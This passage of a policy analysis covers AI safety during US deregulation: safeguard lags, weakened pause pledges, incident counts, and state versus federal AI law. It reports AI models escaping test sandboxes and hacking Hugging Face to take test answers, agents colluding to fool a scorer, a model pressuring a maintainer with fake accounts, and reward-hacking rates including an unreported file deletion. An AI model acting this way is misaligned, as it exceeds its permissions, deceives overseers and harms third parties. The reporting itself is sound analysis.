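A developer can shorten its measured lag by redefining the threshold, without improving its safeguards. In the earlier example, the model crossed the threshold on 1 April and the filters started working 61 days later, on 1 June. If the company redefines the threshold so that the model crosses it on 1 July, the lag becomes −30 days, although the model and the filters have not changed. A fair series would judge every model by the definition in force on one fixed date.

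OpenAI has had two sets of definitions since May 2026, when it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. A model could therefore fall under the older policy for months before the newer one applies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the older policy, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The company says it wants the policy to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models can do. Those are good reasons, but a new Critical threshold would make later lags hard to compare with Astra's.

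Promises to pause matter more than definitions because they limit the lag. If a company will not train or release a dangerous model until the safeguards exist, delays in building them hold up the model but expose nobody to its dangers. Anthropic made such a promise, and in May 2025 it still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In February 2026 it made the promise conditional. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new policy, under which Anthropic will delay a model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

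The condition implies that a pause is useful only when a company is well ahead, because it then keeps the dangerous ability out of the world for a while. Otherwise, rivals will produce the same ability anyway, perhaps with less care. The argument is coherent, but it removes the limit in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In August Anthropic gave a further reason for not pausing. Its 186-page risk report argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI had presumably believed something similar in June.

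OpenAI made its commitments conditional almost a year before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It said it would not do so lightly and would keep its protection at a more demanding level. In practice it became stricter in 2026, pausing twice at what it called great cost. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind that had gone wrong.

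The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind, too, had weakened its pledges to pause. Their finding does not include the date of the change, its wording or Google's reasons, so it does not show whether Google acted before or after its rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their promises within the sixteen months of deregulation, which fits the critics' account. But both new clauses refer to competitors, not to Washington. A law requiring every developer to pause would have made such clauses unnecessary, but Biden's reporting duty did not require pauses. Deregulation could therefore have contributed only by persuading companies that no such law was coming. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants all developers to accept common thresholds and to show at each one that safeguards are in place before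 going further, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. Such a rule would limit every developer's delay in putting safeguards in place, although OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be.

### How much the frameworks promise

The policies were weak to begin with, by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices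 already in use.

Several of the gaps are directly relevant to the lag. Companies tend to promise that they will develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance, so nobody can say what would count as their arrival. Many also keep the right to decide later whether to pause, using phrases such as "may consider". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and because they kept no record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was making a sensible update or backing away from a commitment.

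The scores deserve some caution. SaferAI, which ran the study, measured the frameworks against an approach that three of the study's authors had helped design. The study also graded what the documents contain, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. No framework score from 2025 would have predicted OpenAI's pauses, for example. There are no equivalent scores from 2024, so the median of 18% cannot show whether frameworks improved or declined under deregulation.

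### Slower companies or faster models?

If deregulation delayed safeguards, lags for comparable thresholds should have grown after January 2025, and safeguards that once came before release should have started to come after it. The effect should be larger at companies that had been relying on the prospect of American regulation than at those that answer mainly to other governments. The known cases do not follow this pattern. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI protected or restricted their most worrying models at release, and the long internal lag at OpenAI came after federal policy had begun to reverse. But there is no earlier lag to compare these cases with. Before Opus 4, Anthropic had released every model under its basic protections.

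Even a clear increase would be ambiguous. Suppose a developer begins work on a safeguard when its models reach a warning level some distance below the threshold, and the work takes T months. If the distance is d and capability grows at speed g, the models cross the threshold d/g months after the warning, and the lag is

L = T − d/g.

The same lag can result from faster capability growth or from a company's carelessness under deregulation. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and a company's models will reach the danger threshold in eight. The safeguard arrives two months early, so the lag is −2 months. If capability grows 1.9 times as fast, as METR measured at Anthropic after October 2025, the models reach the threshold in 4.2 months and the lag becomes +1.8 months, even though the company started as promptly and worked as hard as before. The lag would also be +1.8 months if the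 models improved at the old speed but the company became careless under deregulation and started work 3.8 months later.

OpenAI's models solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In December the company said it was planning as though each new model might be High-risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for hacking, and six months later it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Any safeguard that took more than six months to build would have been late unless OpenAI had started on it before reaching High.

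Researchers can tell the two explanations apart if companies publish when they began work on each safeguard and how capable their models were at the time. Carelessness would make companies start later or take longer to build the safeguard, while faster growth in capabilities would shorten only the warning time. Anthropic has published part of this information for Opus 4. It says it decided on stronger protection after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while that model was still well below the threshold. OpenAI outlined its biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level but, by its own assessment, had not reached it.

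## Are serious AI incidents becoming more common?

The main public database lists 362 AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Most are frauds, deepfakes and similar harms that have little to do with catastrophe. The incidents that resemble the early steps of a catastrophe came to light between July and September 2026. In these, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody kept a comparable record before 2025, so these cases cannot establish a trend. They probably happened more because models became more capable than because models behaved worse.

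### What the public records count

Nearly every published trend in AI incidents goes back to two collections, one that people edit and one that software compiles.

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open repository of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to include it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, takes its headline figures from this database. The yearly total of incidents stayed under 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI prefers the database for its stable records, but cautions that it grows slowly and is skewed towards English-language media and widely publicised cases.

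The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor picks out events that meet the OECD's definitions. An incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

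The definition of a hazard is very broad. The combined list grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September to about 19,660 by 5 December 2026. Its OECD entries include a warning about AI from China's spy chief and a South Korean pupil's use of AI and a hidden camera to cheat in school exams.

The total for a past year keeps changing because editors continue to add old cases. TechRound (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, while Stanford HAI reported 362 from the same database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. At least 37 of them concern events in 2025, enough to raise that year's total by about a tenth.

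### Mostly fraud and deepfakes

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's entries by cause and type of harm. Its malicious-use category held 426 incidents, 329 of which were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

Voice-cloning scams can ruin their victims, but they are poor evidence about catastrophic risk. The tools are cheap and don't require a frontier model, and more scams would not bring anyone closer to making a pathogen. Only 11 of Atherton's 148 entries fall under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 for scams and 25 for political manipulation.

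A count also gives every entry the same weight. One of the 148 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. In another, scammers used a fake picture of a missing puppy to demand money from its owners in Florida.

The database is weakest at recording the kinds of incidents that might lead to a catastrophe. Only 2% of the incidents MIT classified happened before a system's release, although companies run some of their most dangerous tests then. Atherton's batch also omits several of the agent incidents from late July because editors hadn't processed them before it closed.

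### Count, rate and severity

The number of AI incidents can rise while the number per hour of use falls. Suppose people use AI agents for 1 billion hours in one year and 4 billion hours in the next, while incidents rise from 200 to 400. The rate then halves, from 200 to 100 incidents per billion hours. If the average damage per incident also rises from $1 million to $3 million, total damage rises sixfold, from $200 million to $1.2 billion, and damage per hour of use rises by half.

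The risk of catastrophe may have risen even though the rate of incidents halved. If each incident has the same small chance of turning into a catastrophe, 400 incidents carry about twice the risk of 200, however much useful work the agents did. But the rate is the better measure of how carefully companies behave, because wider use alone doesn't raise it.

Nobody publishes a good rate of AI incidents relative to use, since that would require data on how much people use AI and for what. The OECD instead divides incidents by the volume of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a 2026 presentation of the OECD's data, found that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events was stable. On its website, the OECD describes the share as falling. Either result weakens the claim that incidents are surging, but news is a bad substitute for use, because more stories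 about data centres and stock prices would lower the share without making AI safer.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations about AI incidents, which gives a more reliable denominator. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported at least one incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, though this may be because they were using AI more.

### How a count rises without more danger

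The number of recorded incidents depends on how many real ones people notice and report. If 1,165 incidents happened in each of 2024 and 2025, but the share that reached the database rose from 20% to 31%, recorded incidents would rise from 233 to about 361. That would match the rise in the published figures almost exactly, even though the danger had not changed.

Atherton, who edits the database, describes how reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo prompted a search back through local coverage for cases that the international press had missed. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

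A new duty to report incidents can have a larger effect on the count. Suppose ten companies each have five serious incidents a year and report none of them. A law then makes them report, and they take more care and have four each. The public count rises from zero to 40, even though the actual number of incidents fell from 50 to 40.

OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X from October 2025 to March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of AI systems scheming or doing something close to it. The cases increased about fivefold in six months, faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour. This is the best sign of a real increase during the months of deregulation. But the spike coincided with a wave of new models and agent software, and the number of agents in use may also have grown faster than the discussion.

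Most misbehaviour of this kind does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, mainly about agents that did more than they were asked or otherwise behaved in unwanted ways. It rates the harm as negligible in 41% of the reports, minor in 38%, and severe (critical or irreversible) in 3.4%.

### The break-ins of 2026

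In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that block such work in its products, and it ran the test in an environment meant to have no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the test's answers from its database. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

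Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The known damage was modest. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines and replace credentials but found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. OpenAI then reviewed its records and found that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts at other services, as well as a few more accounts during other tests (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face seems to have told the public more at first than OpenAI did, judging by the title of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

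Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, where they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

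The UK AISI disclosed a case that involved more deception. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, and that one tried to trick a person into running malicious code. The targets included real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

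Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their AI models. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

The disclosed damage from all these cases combined is much less than that from an ordinary ransomware attack on a hospital. They matter because models gained access that nobody had given them, which is an early step in most accounts of how people might lose control of AI.

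### Worse conduct, stronger models or better disclosure?

Better disclosure explains some of the clustering. Within two months of Hugging Face's announcement, four developers had confirmed break-ins. One likely reason is that the first case prompted other companies to search their records, as OpenAI did when it found the additional accounts. But developers had not become more open in general. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

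Stronger models explain more of the increase in serious incidents. A 2023 model that gained internet access through a misconfigured test would probably have done nothing harmful with it, and no database would have recorded the mistake. Companies may have been making such mistakes for years. OpenAI treats the breach as evidence that hacking abilities previously seen in tests also work on real systems.

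The UK AISI replayed its scenario and got some direct evidence about how models behave. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, which is evidence against a steady decline in models' behavior. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

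Deregulation could have done damage through the conduct of companies, as distinct from the behavior of their models. Running hacking tests with the safeguards off and unreliable containment was careless, and critics of deregulation could fairly say that they had expected carelessness. But they have no record of how well companies contained such tests in 2024, so they can't show that containment got worse. The federal reporting requirement that Trump revoked set no rules for containment.

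Incidents also influence policy. A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress also demanded urgent action to find out what had happened. A year with many incidents can therefore lead to stricter rules, and a simple comparison of the two might make strict rules appear to cause incidents.

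### Where companies have to report

The public learned of the summer's break-ins from a victim, the developers, a government testing institute and the press. The formal reporting channels have so far released almost no information that outsiders could use to count incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*). It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model only if they cause death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around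 controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception clause is likely to apply, and that clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential and requires the office to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the office has received, or whether any of them cover the break-ins.

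New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, but it was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has produced no reports. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The EU's definition is broader than California's because it includes serious harm to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. But the AI Act does not require the office to publish the reports it receives.

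The federal channel for reporting incidents is the newest. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump announced the Force in early October 2026 after meeting AI companies' leaders. The Force is to carry out the White House accord of 29 September. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may also let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). By 16 October the Force had started work under a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

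The warning is hard to reconcile with a voluntary accord, and with the vice president's remarks at the accord's launch. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that he praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A later proposal may have more effect. In November the Force urged agencies to limit the legal liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Fear of liability strongly discourages reporting, so reports should increase if agencies agree. The federal count would then rise in 2027 even if AI had become no more dangerous, and there would be no earlier federal figures to compare it with.

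### Tests with a known denominator

A standardised test avoids many of these problems, because the tester knows how many times each model had the chance to misbehave. The security company Gray Swan launched a public set of such tests on 1 December 2026. To measure reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, it gives AI agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios, runs each scenario several times, and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

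The figures for eight of the 20 models, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal, are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
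| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Neither press attention nor a reporting law can affect these numbers. They differ so much between companies that shared conditions, including federal policy, can't fully explain them. Newer models also tend to do better than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, although the confidence interval for its rate is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's improvement is harder to judge because Flash models are smaller and cheaper than the company's best.

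Cheating on an office task is far from catastrophic, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test. Gray Swan measures one danger more directly by estimating the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons. That chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

An agent that rarely cheats can still cause many incidents if people use it heavily. Suppose one agent gets 10 million tasks a day and cheats as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the tests, while another gets 100,000 and cheats as often as Grok 4.7 did. The first would cheat 80,000 times a day and the second 50,900 times. The UK AISI warns that stronger models may also cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried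 to cheat*.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. The bigger drawback for judging deregulation is that the tracker started almost two years too late. Gray Swan could partly fix this by running models from 2024 through the same 25 scenarios. That would show whether models have started cheating more or less often, but not why.

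Even a test with a known denominator can miss cheating. The UK AISI uses an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions during its evaluations and flag any action that breaks the rules. It checked the monitor against examples people had found by hand, but treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. No prompt in these evaluations told the models to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns in its reasoning about a forbidden action and then took it anyway.

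## Have state AI safety laws survived federal pressure?

The state laws that deal with catastrophic risk have survived. California's is in force, New York's starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a third in 2026, after the White House had threatened to sue states over their AI laws. Colorado's law against discrimination by AI did not survive, because the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled on it. New York's law is also much milder than the bill its legislature first passed, and a company can comply with California's while disclosing very little.

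These laws matter as an indicator because they contain the main binding duties that any American government places on frontier developers. The federal reporting duty ended in January 2025, and the federal testing arrangements made since then are voluntary. If the state laws also ended, only general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, would still bind the companies.

### What the frontier laws require

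Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The act covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

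A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in using its models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

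SB 53 therefore makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors. The law may even reward vagueness, because a company that makes few specific promises is less likely to break one.

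New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, will apply to broadly the same companies as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53. The act gives developers less time to report an incident than California does, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write some rules. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

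Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it is very similar to the other two laws in scope and substance, except that it also requires audits by an independent third party. Its maximum fines are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit rules start a year later.

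Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers sell their models nationwide. People in Texas can read a framework published to comply with California's law, so most of the disclosure would continue if only one of the three laws survived. Opponents in court would have to defeat the laws one at a time, though a winning argument against one would probably work against the others. Congress could override all three with a single act.

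### Colorado's different kind of law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI, required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, did not discriminate unlawfully. It did not address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people make pathogens.

Colorado's AI law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complaining that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

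The lawsuits may have hastened this, but Colorado officials already had doubts. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and the state postponed it in August 2025, months before the Justice Department had a task force for suing states. The episode is evidence that a state law can collapse without a court ruling, and weaker evidence that federal lawyers can win in court.

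### Seven attempts to override the states

Preemption, when federal law overrides state law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. None of the federal attempts since 2025 has produced either.

| Date | Attempt | Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Stop states regulating AI for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
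| November 2025 | Clause for the annual defence bill | Override state AI laws | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Sue states and withhold broadband money | No court ruling against a frontier law |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Persuade Congress to set one light national standard | Not a statute |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Suspend state laws on AI development for three years and add federal duties | A narrower bill took over its frontier provisions |
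| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Declare that federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Replace the state frontier laws with federal ones | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

State AI laws were less secure than the 99–1 vote against the moratorium suggests. The moratorium had real opponents in both parties, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among them. But even Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. Many of the 99 still wanted some form of preemption, and Republican leaders were trying again within five months.

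The December order's more basic weakness was that a president cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wrote within days. The order's task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate trade. There is no federal statute on frontier AI, so the first argument has little basis. The Federal Trade Commission tried to provide one in July 2026 with a proposed statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on either theory as something to watch for.

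The order's threats evidently did not stop every state. Illinois passed its law about six months later, and Pritzker presented it as a substitute for federal action. Capitol News Illinois reported that he told reporters Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked for a veto.

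This indicator started at zero, because no state had a frontier AI law in January 2025. California and New York enacted theirs after the federal deregulation began that year, and three states had such laws by July 2026. Some of that growth may be a reaction to the deregulation.

### Survival on paper and in practice

A state AI safety law can survive in a much weaker form, and New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. It allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and would have taken effect 90 days after signing. The amended law has no ban on release, fines a tenth as large and a start date about nine months later. Hochul signed it little more than a week after Trump's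 order, which is consistent with federal pressure having weakened it. But technology companies had lobbied against the bill since the summer, and California's SB 53 offered a compromise that the industry had already accepted.

Enforcement is harder to judge. In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. In November Bonta sued OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available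 information". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) says the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

Laws against public nuisance and deception are old and apply to any business. If they cover a developer whose models break into other companies' computers, losing SB 53 would matter less than its supporters fear. But SB 53 is supposed to make companies explain their precautions before any harm occurs, and a nuisance suit filed four months after an attack is a poor substitute for that.

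The hardest effect to detect would be legislators not introducing bills because they expect a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but its count covers every kind of AI bill and leaves out those that legislators considered but never introduced. A better test would count only frontier safety bills and compare states that could lose a lot of broadband money with states that couldn't, before and after December 2025. If the threat of losing money deterred legislators, the number of bills introduced should have fallen in the first group relative to the second.

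A simple scorecard can keep these kinds of survival apart. It asks four questions about each law and gives one point for yes, half a point for partly and none for no:

| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still law? | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 | Partly, as a rewritten act: ½ |
| Does it keep the main duties the legislature first passed? | Yes: 1 | Partly: ½ | No: 0 |
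| Did it keep its original start date? | Yes, January 2026: 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Is the state enforcing it? | Partly, with monitoring but no publicly known fine: ½ | Not due until 2027 | Never in force: 0 |
| Total | 3½ out of 4 | 1½ out of 3 | ½ out of 4 |

The scorecard shows a wide gap between California and New York that a simple count of laws would miss. However, it doesn't measure how strong each law was to begin with. California's SB 53 scores well partly because Newsom's 2024 veto of the stricter bill had already removed the provisions that companies most disliked. That happened while Biden was president, so the 2025 deregulation didn't cause it. Colorado's low score has almost no bearing on catastrophic risk.

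### What would replace the state laws?

Opponents of preemption argue that it would remove the only binding safeguards in the country. Supporters argue that fifty states can't sensibly regulate one national industry, and that a federal law could do the same job better. Both arguments can be correct, depending on what the federal law contains.

Critics of the 2025 moratorium were right that it would have replaced state AI laws with, in Bullock's words, "essentially nothing". Supporters of a single rulebook mostly argue from cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if the estimate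 is right, it is mainly an argument against the many state rules on how businesses use AI. Preempting three similar laws that bind a few very large developers would probably contribute little to the total.

The Great American AI Act was a more serious offer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026, soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the timing was probably no coincidence. The draft copied some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from SB 53, so the state laws influenced Congress even as it considered overriding them. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year and the power to license the private organisations that would audit developers.

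Bullock considers this better than what a state can do. Under the Illinois law, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the standards are vague, and no agency has explicit authority to make them precise. Auditors will compete for customers by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards, police conflicts of interest and revoke bad auditors' licences. It could also require substance in frameworks like xAI's.

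But Bullock still judged the draft worse than no bill because of how much state law it would have preempted. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Some commentators thought this covered only the three frontier laws. Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly, by looking at what a state law does rather than how it is labelled. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. A state rule on chatbots for children could be preempted in the same way if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

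The bigger loss would have been laws that states had not yet written. If AI becomes much more dangerous by 2028, states could be ready to pass rules that were politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have blocked them while Congress decided whether to update its own rules. This objection is strong because states have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI safety laws.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Laws protecting minors, laws that apply to everyone and rules on how people use AI would remain. Despite the word "new", the summary names three existing laws as targets: SB 53,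 the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

In return, the bill would put much heavier duties on developers:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
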